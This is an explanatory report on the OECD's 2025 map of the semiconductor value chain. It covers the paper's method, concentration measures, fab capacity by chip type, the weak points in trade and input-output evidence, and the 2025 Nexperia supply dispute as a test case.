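# The OECD's 2025 Map of the Semiconductor Value Chain: Method, Findings and Policy Conclusions

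## What is the OECD paper, and how does it map chip production?

The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* (2025) is a policy paper about how the world produces computer chips and which suppliers and places it relies on to do so. According to its abstract, critical inputs come largely from particular regions, economies specialise in certain parts of production, and trade dependencies are growing.

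The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that gathers statistics and advises its mostly high-income members on policy, published the 57-page paper on 24 June 2025 as No. 182 in its Science, Technology and Industry Policy Papers. A value chain is the sequence of activities that turns ideas and raw materials into a product. The map divides this sequence into segments, such as chip design or the supply of manufacturing equipment. The paper's subtitle is "Working towards identifying dependencies and vulnerabilities". A dependency is reliance on an input from a particular supplier or place. It becomes a vulnerability when an interruption would do serious harm because no substitute is available in time.

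### Why the OECD drew a map

Chips ran short from late 2020, and carmakers stopped assembly lines because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars each. Governments responded with funding, including through the United States' CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 and the European Union's Chips Act in 2023. The OECD cites the shortages and the new public support as its reasons for convening the Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network, a forum of government officials, in 2023. Such support can have harmful side effects, and to avoid them governments need to know what capacity already exists and what other governments are funding. If ten governments each pay for the same kind of factory, for example, they may end up with too much of one chip and too little of another.

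In *Speaking the same chip language*, OECD economists Samek and Silva (2024) write that the network brought together senior officials from 38 economies by late 2024. They describe three workstreams. The first, which includes the 2025 paper, maps dependencies and bottlenecks by gathering comparable data on production capacity and charting the value chain's segments and main actors. The second keeps an inventory of government policies that support domestic chip industries. The third prepares officials for disruption through scenarios and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do.

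Officials needed common categories before they could pool data. The OECD provided them in 2024 in *Chips, Nodes and Wafers*, a taxonomy of chips and the plants that make them. It divides chips into four broad types: logic chips, which calculate; memory chips, which store data; analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage; and all other chips. These types are divided into finer classes, such as central processing units and graphics processing units. The "nodes" in the title are process nodes, generations of fabrication technology labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits.

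The other half of the taxonomy covers fabs, the plants that build circuits on wafers. For each fab, the OECD framework has entries for location, ownership, operating status, capability (which chip types and process technologies) and capacity (how much the plant can produce, and the size of its clean room). Separating capability from capacity is useful because an economy can have a great deal of capacity but no fab that could make a phone's processor, which a single total would not show.

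### From a design to a finished chip

An AI accelerator, a chip designed for the large amount of repetitive arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires, passes through every stage of the chain. An annex to the OECD's December 2024 report, *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines*, divides chip production into four steps: design, wafer production, fabrication, and a combined step of assembly, testing and packaging. The report refers readers to the mapping paper, then forthcoming, for more detail.

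Suppose Nvidia, the American chip company, wants a new accelerator. Before manufacturing begins, its engineers decide what the chip must do, plan its architecture and validate the design on a test bench. The chip will hold billions of transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its logic. That is too many to place by hand, so the engineers use electronic design automation software. They can also license ready-made circuit blocks, called IP (intellectual property) cores, from vendors that sell only these, instead of drawing every circuit themselves. Design needs little plant and machinery, but the OECD cites a 2021 estimate from Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association that it accounts for about half of the value added in the whole chain.

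Nvidia is a "fabless" firm, which means it designs and sells chips but pays a foundry, a company that runs fabs for other firms, to make them. Google, which designs accelerators for its own data centres, is what the OECD calls a system firm. An integrated device manufacturer such as Intel can do everything from design to packaging itself, though it may contract out some of the work.

The accelerator is built on a wafer, a disc of silicon. To make wafers, a specialist producer heats and cools silicon until it forms a cylinder with a highly ordered crystal structure, then slices the cylinder and polishes the slices. Tiny amounts of other elements called dopants, such as boron or phosphorus, adjust how the wafer conducts electricity.

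Wafer fabrication, or front-end manufacturing, puts the circuits onto the wafer. The foundry deposits a layer of material and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern from a plate called a photomask onto the photoresist. Etching removes the unwanted material, and an ion implanter embeds dopants where the design calls for them. The foundry strips off the remaining photoresist and begins again with the next layer. After hundreds of such operations, the wafer carries many copies of the accelerator.

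Assembly, test and packaging (ATP), or back-end manufacturing, turns the wafer into usable chips. A plant slices the wafer into individual dies, encloses each die in a protective package with electrical connections, and tests the result for defects and performance. This stage is more complicated for an accelerator, because its package usually holds stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The memory comes from different fabs, often in a different country, and the accelerator can't be completed until both parts arrive. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a December 2025 paper on fabrication capacity, notes that such advanced packaging blurs the boundary between front-end and back-end work.

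Each step has its own suppliers, and the OECD annex on the Philippines lists the main ones:

| Step | Firms that carry it out | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Fabless firms, system firms, integrated device manufacturers | Design automation software, IP cores |
| Wafer production | Specialist wafer producers | Silicon, dopants, crystal-growing furnaces, crystal-machining tools, ion implanters |
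| Wafer fabrication | Foundries, integrated device manufacturers | Photomasks, photoresists, speciality gases and chemicals; tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning, polishing and inspection |
| ATP | Outsourced assembly and test firms, integrated device manufacturers | Lead frames, plastic or ceramic packaging, bonding wires, epoxy resins; dicing, assembly and testing equipment |

The accelerator's route crosses borders more than once. *The global semiconductor value chain* (Kleinhans and Baisakova, 2020) describes American fabless firms that rely on foundries in Taiwan (called Chinese Taipei in OECD documents). Those foundries rely on equipment, chemicals and wafers from the United States, Europe and Japan, so the United States is both a customer of the foundries and a supplier to them. A list of segments would not show this, so a map of the chain also has to trace the links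 between countries.

### How the map looks for dependencies

According to its abstract, the OECD paper identifies the key segments of the semiconductor value chain and their actors, inputs and datasets. It examines each segment for bottlenecks and vulnerabilities, and analyses the linkages between countries.

For wafer fabrication, the December 2025 capacity paper combines the OECD's own desk research with commercial databases from SEMI, an industry association, and TechInsights, a research company. The resulting dataset covers 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production, 53 under construction and 54 planned. The OECD measures capacity in wafer starts per month, the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, and converts the figures to 8-inch equivalents because fabs use wafers of different sizes. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer, so a fab that can start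 40,000 12-inch wafers a month has a capacity of 90,000 8-inch equivalents. The measure doesn't reflect what is on the wafer or how many of the chips work, so a wafer of accelerators counts the same as a wafer of simple power chips.

That database covers only front-end fabs. An analyst needs other evidence, such as firms' market shares or trade flows, to study design, equipment, materials or packaging. The library record for the OECD's mapping paper includes market shares and exports among its subject terms.

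A bottleneck is a segment or input whose limited supply holds back the rest of the chain. To identify one, you need to know how much a stage can deliver and whether anything else could do the same job. For example, if every packaging line suited to accelerators is full, extra wafers from the foundry yield no extra accelerators. This can happen even if the packaging lines are in the buyer's own country. The separate analysis of links between countries covers who buys what from whom.

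Customs records answer much of this question for physical goods. Customs offices around the world share a classification called the Harmonized System, in which heading 8542 covers integrated circuits and heading 8541 covers diodes, transistors and similar devices. Georgia Tech Panama's *The State of Semiconductor Trade in Latin America* uses these codes to divide finished devices into six groups, including logic and memory, and puts parts (codes 8541.90 and 8542.90) into a seventh, which separates trade in components from trade in assembled products. But the codes are too coarse to distinguish an accelerator chip from a cheap washing machine controller, since both fall under "processors and controllers". Design licences and software subscriptions cross borders without a customs declaration, so the design segment hardly appears in these records.

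The abstract of the mapping paper mentions growing trade dependencies but gives no database, product codes, years or index for them. A separate 2026 OECD study, *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Costa Rica*, describes a method for analysing chip trade. It takes data from UN Comtrade, the United Nations database of trade statistics, sorts the goods into groups such as raw materials, manufacturing equipment and finished chips, and then applies two indicators.

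The first, revealed comparative advantage, measures specialisation. In its usual form, it divides a product group's share of one economy's exports by that group's share of world exports. If chips make up 6% of an economy's exports and 3% of the world's, the result is 2. A result above 1 counts as relative specialisation.

Concentration, the degree to which a few economies or firms account for the supply of something, calls for a different tool. The Costa Rica study uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists also apply to mergers and market power. The calculation squares each supplier's share and adds up the squares:

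HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Three suppliers with 60%, 30% and 10% of a market give 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Five suppliers with equal shares give 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, and a single supplier gives 1. Squaring the shares gives large ones extra weight, so the 60% supplier contributes 0.36 of the 0.46.

The value of the index depends on which version is used. A common standardised form, (HHI − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) for n suppliers, rescales the result so that equal shares always give 0. On that scale, the market with three suppliers scores 0.19 instead of 0.46. The OECD uses a standardised index to measure how far a few firms dominate sales in Costa Rican industries, and treats values above 0.3 as high. The index describes a country's reliance on its suppliers when calculated over that country's imports, and how few economies supply everyone when calculated over world exports.

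The OECD identifies Costa Rica's dependencies by computing the index for each product the country imports and applying further criteria. Each pairing of a product and a supplying economy that meets the test counts as one dependency. The total fell from 22 in 2012–14 to 18 in 2019–21. Dependencies involving finished semiconductor products fell from seven to four, and those involving manufacturing equipment fell from six to five. Ten of the 18 dependencies in the later period were on the United States. The count shows the direction of change, but it gives a minor component the same weight as a machine that a plant cannot run without.

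Customs data do not show how much a country relies on chips that arrive inside other goods. A carmaker that imports finished electronic control units, for example, depends on chips without importing any directly. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* (Haramboure et al., 2023) addresses this problem with input-output tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from the others. Analysts can use these tables to trace chips through several rounds of purchases to the industries that finally use them. However, the tables cover whole industries, so they do not separate accelerators from memory chips.

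## Where does the map show production and inputs to be concentrated?

The abstract of the OECD's mapping paper gives no shares to support its conclusions that inputs are concentrated, economies are specialised and trade dependencies are growing. It also does not identify any bottlenecks. Figures for each segment have to come from other OECD publications, academic papers and industry data.

Trade data support the first two conclusions. According to EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, nine countries, among them Germany, Japan, the United States and the Netherlands, dominate trade in the materials and equipment used to make chips. Taiwan, China and South Korea have led exports of finished chips since the early 2010s, though the leading exporter varies across 75 chip types. The evidence for growing dependencies is weaker. A stable group of leading exporters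 doesn't show that dependence is growing, though they may be selling more each year to the same customers. The OECD's own count of Costa Rica's import dependencies fell during the 2010s.

Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* gives the broadest set of shares by economy. It is a trade-press article about a briefing from the Global Security & Innovation Summit, whose data came from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. The figures are percentages of the world total, and a dash means the article gives no figure.

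| Segment | United States | EU | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 51 | 10 | – | – | – | 6 |
| Design software and IP | 68 | 25 | – | – | – | 3 |
| Manufacturing equipment | 47 | 18 | 26 | – | – | – |
| Materials | – | – | 12 | 18 | 28 | – |
| Wafer fabrication | 10 | 8 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Assembly, test and packaging | 3 | 3 | – | – | 28 | 30 |

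Evertiq gives no years for the shares and, for most segments, doesn't state whether they measure sales, value added or capacity, so the rows can't safely be compared.

An economy's apparent importance can depend heavily on the measure used. American firms had 56% of the world market for semiconductor devices in 2024, according to Yole Group's *Semiconductor Industry 2025*, yet the United States has only 10% of wafer fabrication in the table. Both figures can be right because the first is based on the firm's nationality and the second on the plant's location. An Nvidia processor made in a Taiwanese fab adds to the American share of sales and to the Taiwanese share of fabrication.

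### Raw materials and silicon wafers

China is the main source of several minerals that chipmakers need. In 2025 it produced about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, 87% of its silicon metal and 79% of its tungsten, according to United States Geological Survey figures that Akimitsu (2026) compiled in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the inputs behind AI. Gallium goes into compounds for radio and power chips, and tungsten forms some of the electrical contacts inside a chip.

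Akimitsu also calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each material, on the scale from 0 to 10,000 that American competition authorities use. They regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The score for gallium, which measures concentration in production and not trade, rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025, after the last producers outside China stopped.

Akimitsu argues that China leads in gallium and silicon because the processing plants are there, so other countries could reduce the concentration by building their own. Geology explains little of the lead. Gallium occurs in trace amounts in aluminium ores, and producers recover it while processing them. Silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust.

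However, a country's share of the world's silicon metal does not indicate its share of the silicon used in chips, because much of the metal goes into aluminium alloys, silicones and solar panels, and chip wafers need far purer silicon. *Purer than pure* (2025), a study of silicon, aluminium, neon and gold, shows that purity requirements limit the chip industry's supply to a few industries and factories and make chipmakers dependent on industries, such as steel, that produce mainly for other customers. A country may therefore have plenty of a raw material but no plant that can make it pure enough.

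The leading suppliers of polished wafers differ from those of the silicon used to make them. Five firms supply about 90% of silicon wafers, according to analyst estimates for 2025 that Akimitsu cites without stating whether they measure sales or volume. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, names Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, both Japanese, as major suppliers.

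These inputs can hold up production even though they cost little. In the annex to the OECD's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Mexico*, raw materials account for only about 5% of the value added in the chain. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to separate the effect of a higher price from the effect of a lost supply. For a small change in an input's price:

percentage change in unit cost = input's share of unit cost × percentage change in input price

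Suppose gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip. A 10% rise in its price then adds 0.01% to that cost, which a manufacturer would hardly notice. But if no gallium is available, the manufacturer can't make the chip.

### Chemicals and gases

Making an integrated circuit can take more than a thousand steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures that Marciniak cites. The supply of these chemicals is harder to measure than that of a single metal because each has its own producers and purity standards.

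Marciniak names the leading firms but does not give their shares. Three Japanese firms, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, are important suppliers of photoresists. High-purity industrial gases come from Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products, which have their roots in Germany, France and the United States.

Before a fab uses a new supplier's chemical, it has to know the chemical's purity and test whether it works in the fab's own process. Marciniak notes that this qualification can take a long time. A second producer may therefore be unable to supply a particular fab quickly, even if it already makes a chemical with the right formula.

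The materials row in Evertiq's table doesn't fit this picture well. It puts Taiwan at 28%, South Korea at 18% and Japan at only 12%, despite the Japanese firms' position in wafers and photoresists. The figures may show where the fabs buying the materials are located, since Taiwan and South Korea have many large fabs. Evertiq doesn't define the measure, so the row is weak evidence about where the materials come from.

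### Manufacturing equipment

American, Japanese and European suppliers together hold 91% of the equipment segment, according to Evertiq. Akimitsu, citing Yole, reports that five firms had 70% of the market for wafer fabrication equipment in 2025. Marciniak lists the leading suppliers as ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

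A fab has less choice of supplier than shares of the whole equipment market suggest. The leading suppliers mostly make machines for different tasks, including deposition, etching and inspection, and a fab needs machines for all of these tasks. An extra etching machine cannot replace a missing lithography machine, so the number of firms that can supply each kind of machine is what matters.

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so its share is 100% and the concentration index is at its maximum of 10,000. The EU's 18% share of equipment does not show this monopoly.

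EUV matters because the patterns on advanced chips are very small, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer detail. Argon-fluoride immersion machines, an older type, use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so ASML's machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

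According to the OECD's December 2025 capacity paper, nodes at 40nm and below depend on immersion lithography. Nodes at 5nm and below also require EUV, which is why the OECD treats everything below 6nm as a separate range. Manufacturers use the 3nm, 4nm and 5nm nodes for AI accelerators in data centres, the main processors in the latest phones, and high-performance computer and server chips. All these chips are therefore made with machines from a single company.

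### Design and design software

Evertiq's figures give the United States 51% of chip design and 68% of design software and IP. China's shares of these segments, 6% and 3%, are the smallest it has in the article, which gives no Chinese figures for equipment or materials.

Three firms had 74% of the market for electronic design automation software in 2025, according to TrendForce data in Akimitsu's paper. Marciniak names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the principal suppliers. The market's concentration index is 2,030, about the same as for a market of five equal-sized firms (10,000 ÷ 2,030 ≈ 4.9). This is much lower than the index for EUV machines but still above the American authorities' threshold.

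The country shares depend partly on how analysts classify these companies. Siemens is German, but it built its chip-design business on Mentor Graphics, an American company it bought in 2017. Analysts who classify by ownership will count that business's sales as European, while those who classify by where the engineers work may count many of them as American.

In the annex on Mexico, the OECD puts design software and IP together at about 4% of the value added in the chain. Marciniak explains that the segment is still hard to replace because the software, circuit libraries and foundry's process files have to work together, and engineers need experience with all of them. The process files describe how the foundry manufactures chips, and the design software uses them to check whether the foundry can make a circuit. Arm is the most important commercial licensor of processor designs, and RISC-V,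 an open set of specifications, supports a growing alternative.

Akimitsu cites an analyst estimate that one supplier had about 86% of the market for the accelerators themselves in 2025. Akimitsu doesn't name the supplier, but Marciniak describes Nvidia as the central seller of these chips and AMD as its main competitor. Akimitsu also doesn't specify whether the estimate includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Excluding them would raise Nvidia's share.

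### Wafer fabrication

The evidence is strongest for wafer fabrication, because the OECD has counted capacity fab by fab. As of September 2025, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had 87% of the world's capacity in production. Evertiq's shares for the same five economies add up to 86%.

The ten largest companies have about half of world capacity. Capacity is less concentrated than the production of EUV machines or gallium, but the degree varies by economy. In Japan, 73 companies operate at least one fab, and the largest five (Kioxia, Sony, Toshiba, Micron and Renesas) have 58% of the country's capacity. Micron is an American company, but it is included because the OECD counts capacity by plant location. Capacity is more concentrated in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Germany than in Japan. China is the only one of the nine largest producers where the top five companies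 have less than half of capacity.

World totals combine very different chips, so the OECD also divides capacity into six types. Power and discrete chips control electrical current. Mature logic covers nodes of 20nm and above, and advanced logic covers smaller nodes. Commodity memory means DRAM, the working memory of computers, and NAND, the flash memory that stores files. Specialty memory includes NOR flash, which often holds the code that starts up a device. The table shows the three leading economies for each type, with in-production capacity in millions of wafer starts per month, converted to 8-inch equivalents.

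| Chip type | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | Taiwan, 1.55 | United States, 0.84 | China, 0.39 |
| Mature logic | China, 4.23 | Taiwan, 2.48 | Japan, 1.24 |
| Analog | China, 3.64 | Taiwan, 2.09 | United States, 1.90 |
| Power and discrete | China, 6.28 | Taiwan, 2.42 | Japan, 1.60 |
| Commodity memory | South Korea, 4.58 | China, 2.37 | Japan, 2.21 |
| Specialty memory | Taiwan, 1.18 | China, 0.92 | United States, 0.67 |

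Adding up an economy's figures across the rows would overstate its capacity, because many fabs can make several types of chip and the OECD counts a fab's full capacity under each one. A plant that can start 40,000 wafers a month and make both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each total, even though it can't start 40,000 wafers of each in the same month. The OECD also could not assign 375 fabs in the dataset to any type. For these reasons, it describes the results as rough indicators.

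The rankings are still informative where the gaps are wide. China has more than twice Taiwan's capacity for power chips, and South Korea has nearly twice China's capacity for commodity memory. The OECD counts 475 fabs that can make power chips, but only 79 that can make commodity memory and 48 that can make advanced logic.

The breakdown also shows that some economies specialise much more than others. Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity is in the range from 6nm to just under 22nm, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make so much memory there. American capacity is spread across a wide range of nodes. China and Taiwan are among the five largest producers of all six chip types, so the OECD's finding about specialisation describes South Korea better than it describes China or Taiwan.

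Even the largest producer may not make enough chips for its own electronics factories. According to Yole Group, China's foundry capacity equals 112% of its domestic demand for electronics but only 71% of its electronics assembly. The figures differ because Chinese factories assemble many devices for customers abroad.

The figures for advanced logic are too broad for AI accelerators because they cover every node below 20nm, including older ones that don't need EUV. Taiwan's lead over the United States may be larger at the newest nodes. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92%. He labels this a 2025 figure but cites a 2021 study among his sources, so the number may predate the production of advanced chips at the Arizona fab of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. Marciniak reports from TSMC's accounts that the company earned 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue from nodes of 7nm and below.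 This figure measures TSMC's reliance on advanced chips, not its share of the world market.

The memory stacks in an accelerator's package are high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM that exchanges data quickly with the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the entire market. According to Counterpoint Research data for 2025, which Akimitsu cites, the largest supplier has about 57% of the market, and the market's concentration index is 4,174. The other two must therefore have about 22% and 21%, since 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174. The two South Korean suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, together have more than three-quarters of the market.

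### Assembly, test and packaging

According to Evertiq's figures, China has 30% of assembly, testing and packaging (ATP) capacity and Taiwan has 28%, while the United States and the EU have 3% each. The OECD has no count of packaging plants to check these shares against.

Assembly, testing and packaging (ATP) needs less investment than wafer fabrication, which takes nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital expenditure. In its annex on Mexico, the OECD cites estimates that ATP accounts for 10% to 15% of capital expenditure and about 5% of the industry's value added. Lower costs make it easier for new producers to enter conventional packaging, but not the packaging of AI accelerators.

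TSMC performed about 90% of the advanced packaging for accelerators in 2025, according to TrendForce data that Akimitsu cites. This packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory through a layer of very fine wiring. The 90% refers to CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), TSMC's name for its own method, and TSMC's share would be smaller if the definition included rival methods from Intel and Samsung. The narrow definition is the relevant one for accelerators designed around CoWoS, because their makers would have to redesign the package to use another method.

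## How far does the evidence show vulnerability, and not only concentration?

A large market share shows that a supplier matters, but not what would happen if it stopped delivering. The OECD promised only progress on that second question when it put "working towards" in the mapping paper's subtitle, and the evidence so far justifies its caution.

The harm from an interruption depends on whether a substitute exists, how much stock buyers hold, how long they need to switch, and who uses the chips. For a factory whose only supplier stops completely, a rough formula combines stocks and switching time:

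weeks of lost production = (length of the interruption or time to switch, whichever is shorter) − weeks of stock

A factory that has three weeks of stock and needs 16 weeks to approve another supplier would lose five weeks of production in an eight-week interruption. A factory with ten weeks of stock would lose none, even if it bought from the same dominant supplier. Market share isn't part of this calculation, though it can affect the time to switch, because a buyer with few alternative suppliers may have to wait for one of them to expand production.

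The OECD paper sets out to find vulnerabilities, but its abstract doesn't mention inventories, the time needed to switch suppliers or the industries that use the chips. The main findings all describe reliance, not the damage that losing a supplier would cause. The OECD is more open about this gap in its December 2025 capacity paper, which concludes that commercial datasets "are not sufficient for answering key policy questions", including how to assess dependencies.

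### What trade data miss

Customs records leave out design licences and software. If a government barred its software firms from serving a foreign chip designer, that designer could be in serious trouble long before any trade figure changed. The OECD's 2023 input-output paper, *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, relies instead on revenue estimates from the consultancy McKinsey for this part of the chain.

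Trade figures can also mislead when goods cross several borders. Suppose a German fab sends a finished wafer worth $1,000 to China, where a plant cuts it up, packages the chips and sends them back to Germany for $1,500. The two shipments add $2,500 to world trade, although the chips are worth only $1,500. German import figures may show $1,500 of Chinese chips, even though two-thirds of the value came from Germany. In this example Germany relies on China for packaging, so another German fab would not reduce that reliance.

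Customs records also don't show who owns the exporter. Ownership is hard to establish even from commercial databases. The OECD gives the example of STMicroelectronics, which is incorporated in the Netherlands and has its legal headquarters in Switzerland. Its largest fab capacity is in Singapore, followed by France and Italy, yet most databases list it as Swiss or Italian. Ownership matters in a dispute because a government can put pressure on a company through its parent or headquarters as well as its plants.

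### Tracing chips to the industries that use them

The 2023 input-output paper, *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, is the OECD's best evidence on who uses chips. Standard input-output tables put chips in the same industry as computers, phones and other electronics, so a carmaker's purchase of a microcontroller looks the same as its purchase of a display. The paper splits this industry into semiconductors and all other information and communications technology (ICT) and electronics.

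The OECD began with five economies whose national tables already list chips separately: South Korea, Japan, Malaysia, Taiwan and the United States. Together these produced 75% of the world's semiconductor value added in 2018. For other economies, it used the purchasing pattern of a similar chip industry. For example, it used Malaysia's pattern for China and the average of Japan's and the United States' patterns for EU members.

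The import estimates start from the assumption that chips make up the same share of an industry's imported electronics as of its domestic electronics. They are then adjusted to fit customs data. If the first estimate implied that German industries bought $12 billion of chips from Taiwan, but customs recorded $9 billion, each industry's figure would be cut by a quarter. The cut would make each industry's total electronics purchases too low, so the next step corrects those totals. The two steps repeat until the estimates match both the customs data and the industry totals.

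The completed table makes it possible to calculate indirect use. Let A be a matrix of how much of each input every industry needs for a dollar of output, and let Y be final demand, which is mainly what households, governments and investors buy. Total output, X, is:

X = (I − A)⁻¹Y = Y + AY + A²Y + …

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Y is the finished goods, AY is the inputs that go directly into them, A²Y is the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Suppose carmakers buy $1 of chips and $20 of other electronics for every $100 of cars, and every $100 of those electronics requires $10 of chips. AY then includes $1 of chips and A²Y adds $2, so $100 of cars requires at least $3 of chips. Customs records of the carmakers' own chip imports would show no more than $1.

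Chips account for about 8% of the value of final products in other ICT and electronics, compared with 2% for primary energy (coal, oil and gas). In six other industries, including machinery and motor vehicles, chips are about as important as primary energy. Production is also concentrated. Five economies accounted for about three-quarters of semiconductor value added in 2018. The combined share of China, South Korea and Taiwan was about 20% in 1995. By 2018 it was around 60% according to the paper's summary, or "more than 50%" according to its main text.

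The paper concludes that chipmaking is both the most geographically concentrated industry in its data and the furthest from final consumers. A stoppage in one economy could therefore affect many industries elsewhere. This is good evidence of exposure, but exposure did not predict harm well in the shortage that began in 2020. Makers of other electronics rely on chips the most, yet carmakers suffered more. The paper cites an OECD estimate that lost car production lowered Germany's GDP by 1.5% in the first nine months of 2021.

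The paper offers several reasons for the difference, none of which appear in an input-output table. Electronics makers account for about half of the demand for chips, which may give them bargaining power, and they tend to buy directly from chipmakers. Carmakers often buy through other suppliers, so they didn't see the shortage coming, and they kept little stock. Chips for cars are also less profitable on average, and chipmakers tended to serve more profitable lines first.

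*Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor value chain* (Haramboure, Guilhoto and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides on the same project, lists two drawbacks of the tables. They treat all chips as one industry, and they leave out machinery, which national accounts treat as investment rather than as an input to current production. The tables therefore don't show a fab's dependence on ASML's EUV machines. This omission matters less in a short crisis, since a fab can usually keep running the machines it already has.

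The 2023 paper also acknowledges that its tables don't account for substitutes or inventories, and that doing so would require a model of how firms behave. The national tables date from 2010 to 2016, and the trade data end in 2018. The figures for China deserve particular caution because Malaysia's chip industry is strongest in assembly and testing, while China also has many fabs.

### Whether one fab can replace another

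The December 2025 capacity paper has more to offer on substitutes. The OECD distinguishes two kinds of substitutability. Chip substitutability is the ability to replace a chip in a product with another that does the same job with little loss of performance. Fab substitutability is the ability to move a chip's production to another plant. The paper's data bear mainly on the second, through a count of the chip types that each fab can make:

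| Chip type | Fabs able to make it | Share making nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 48 | 96% |
| Commodity memory | 79 | More than 88% |
| Power and discrete | 475 | 54% |
| Analog | 345 | 27% |
| Mature logic | 244 | About 25% |
| Specialty memory | 72 | 1% |

Mixed fabs can change what they produce as the market changes, which should help when one kind of mature chip runs short. Advanced logic fabs can't help in the same way. But the 96% figure is based on a count of chip types, so it doesn't show whether one advanced logic fab could take over another's work, such as whether Samsung could make Nvidia's accelerators if TSMC's fabs stopped.

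Two fabs at the same process node may be poor substitutes for each other. The OECD gives the example of a company that needs a second source for a power-management chip. The chip uses a 40nm process with BCD, a technology that combines analog, logic and power circuits. Another foundry's 40nm process won't be much use if it is designed for radio chips. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, ties customers even more closely to one foundry.

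The OECD's conclusion that a fab optimised for analog or power chips "cannot produce logic or memory chips" is too strong. In its own data, roughly 40% of fabs able to make mature logic can also make analog and power chips. The executive summary refers to advanced logic, which fits the data better.

A suitable fab may also be closed to outside customers. Integrated device manufacturers generally use their fabs for their own business unless they also offer foundry services. According to the OECD, most foundry capacity among the 50 largest manufacturers is in China and Taiwan. These are also the only economies where foundries have more than half of domestic capacity. A chip design company elsewhere may have several fabs with the right equipment nearby but be unable to use any of them.

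The OECD gives no confidence intervals for its capacity figures because they are its data suppliers' informed guesses about each fab, not direct measurements. The figures also record the maximum a fab can process, so they don't show how many extra wafers it could start in an emergency. Double counting mixed fabs makes the supply of substitutes look larger than it is.

The commercial databases often disagree about what a fab can make. Samsung's foundry business lists eleven logic nodes on its website, from 3nm to 180nm. According to the OECD, SEMI's database has five, two of which (9nm and 11nm) aren't on Samsung's list, and TechInsights has eight. SEMI gives only one node per fab, often the most advanced, so the data tend to overstate capacity at the smallest nodes. The OECD thinks China's actual capacity is probably higher than its estimate, since companies there have little incentive to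 disclose it while other governments worry about overcapacity.

### The Nexperia dispute as a test

In autumn 2025 a political dispute cut off supplies from Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) attributes the decision to concerns that Nexperia's chief executive had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The trade publication Just Auto reports that the order barred the company from relocating parts of its business without government approval. On 4 October China restricted exports of the chips that Nexperia made there.

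European customers were exposed because Nexperia depends on China to package its chips. It makes most of its chips in Europe but packages about 70% of those in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia warns of China chip risks* (2025). S&P Global cites Wingtech's chairman as saying that mainland China has about 80% of Nexperia's capacity for finished products, and that one plant in Dongguan has 70% of that share. The plant would then have about 56% of Nexperia's total capacity for finished products (0.8 × 0.7).

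Other companies made the same types of chip, but the European carmakers' association ACEA warned that approving new suppliers and building up production would take "several months", while stocks would last "only a few weeks", European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage* reports. Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025) notes that carmakers had already raised their inventories after the earlier shortage.

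Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after China imposed the restrictions. It had begun to cut output in the United States and Canada the day before, according to Jiji Press' *Honda Halts Production at Mexico Plant amid Chip Shortage* (2025). Reuters' *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers* (2025) reported that other carmakers were still asking their suppliers whether they had enough chips in stock.

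By the formula above, a few weeks of stock and several months to switch could have meant months of lost production. China limited the damage by announcing exemptions for some exports on 1 November, and the Dutch government later suspended its order. But by then Nexperia had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory because the local unit refused to pay, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). The European fabs and the Chinese plant depended on each other because the plant turned the fabs' wafers into finished chips.

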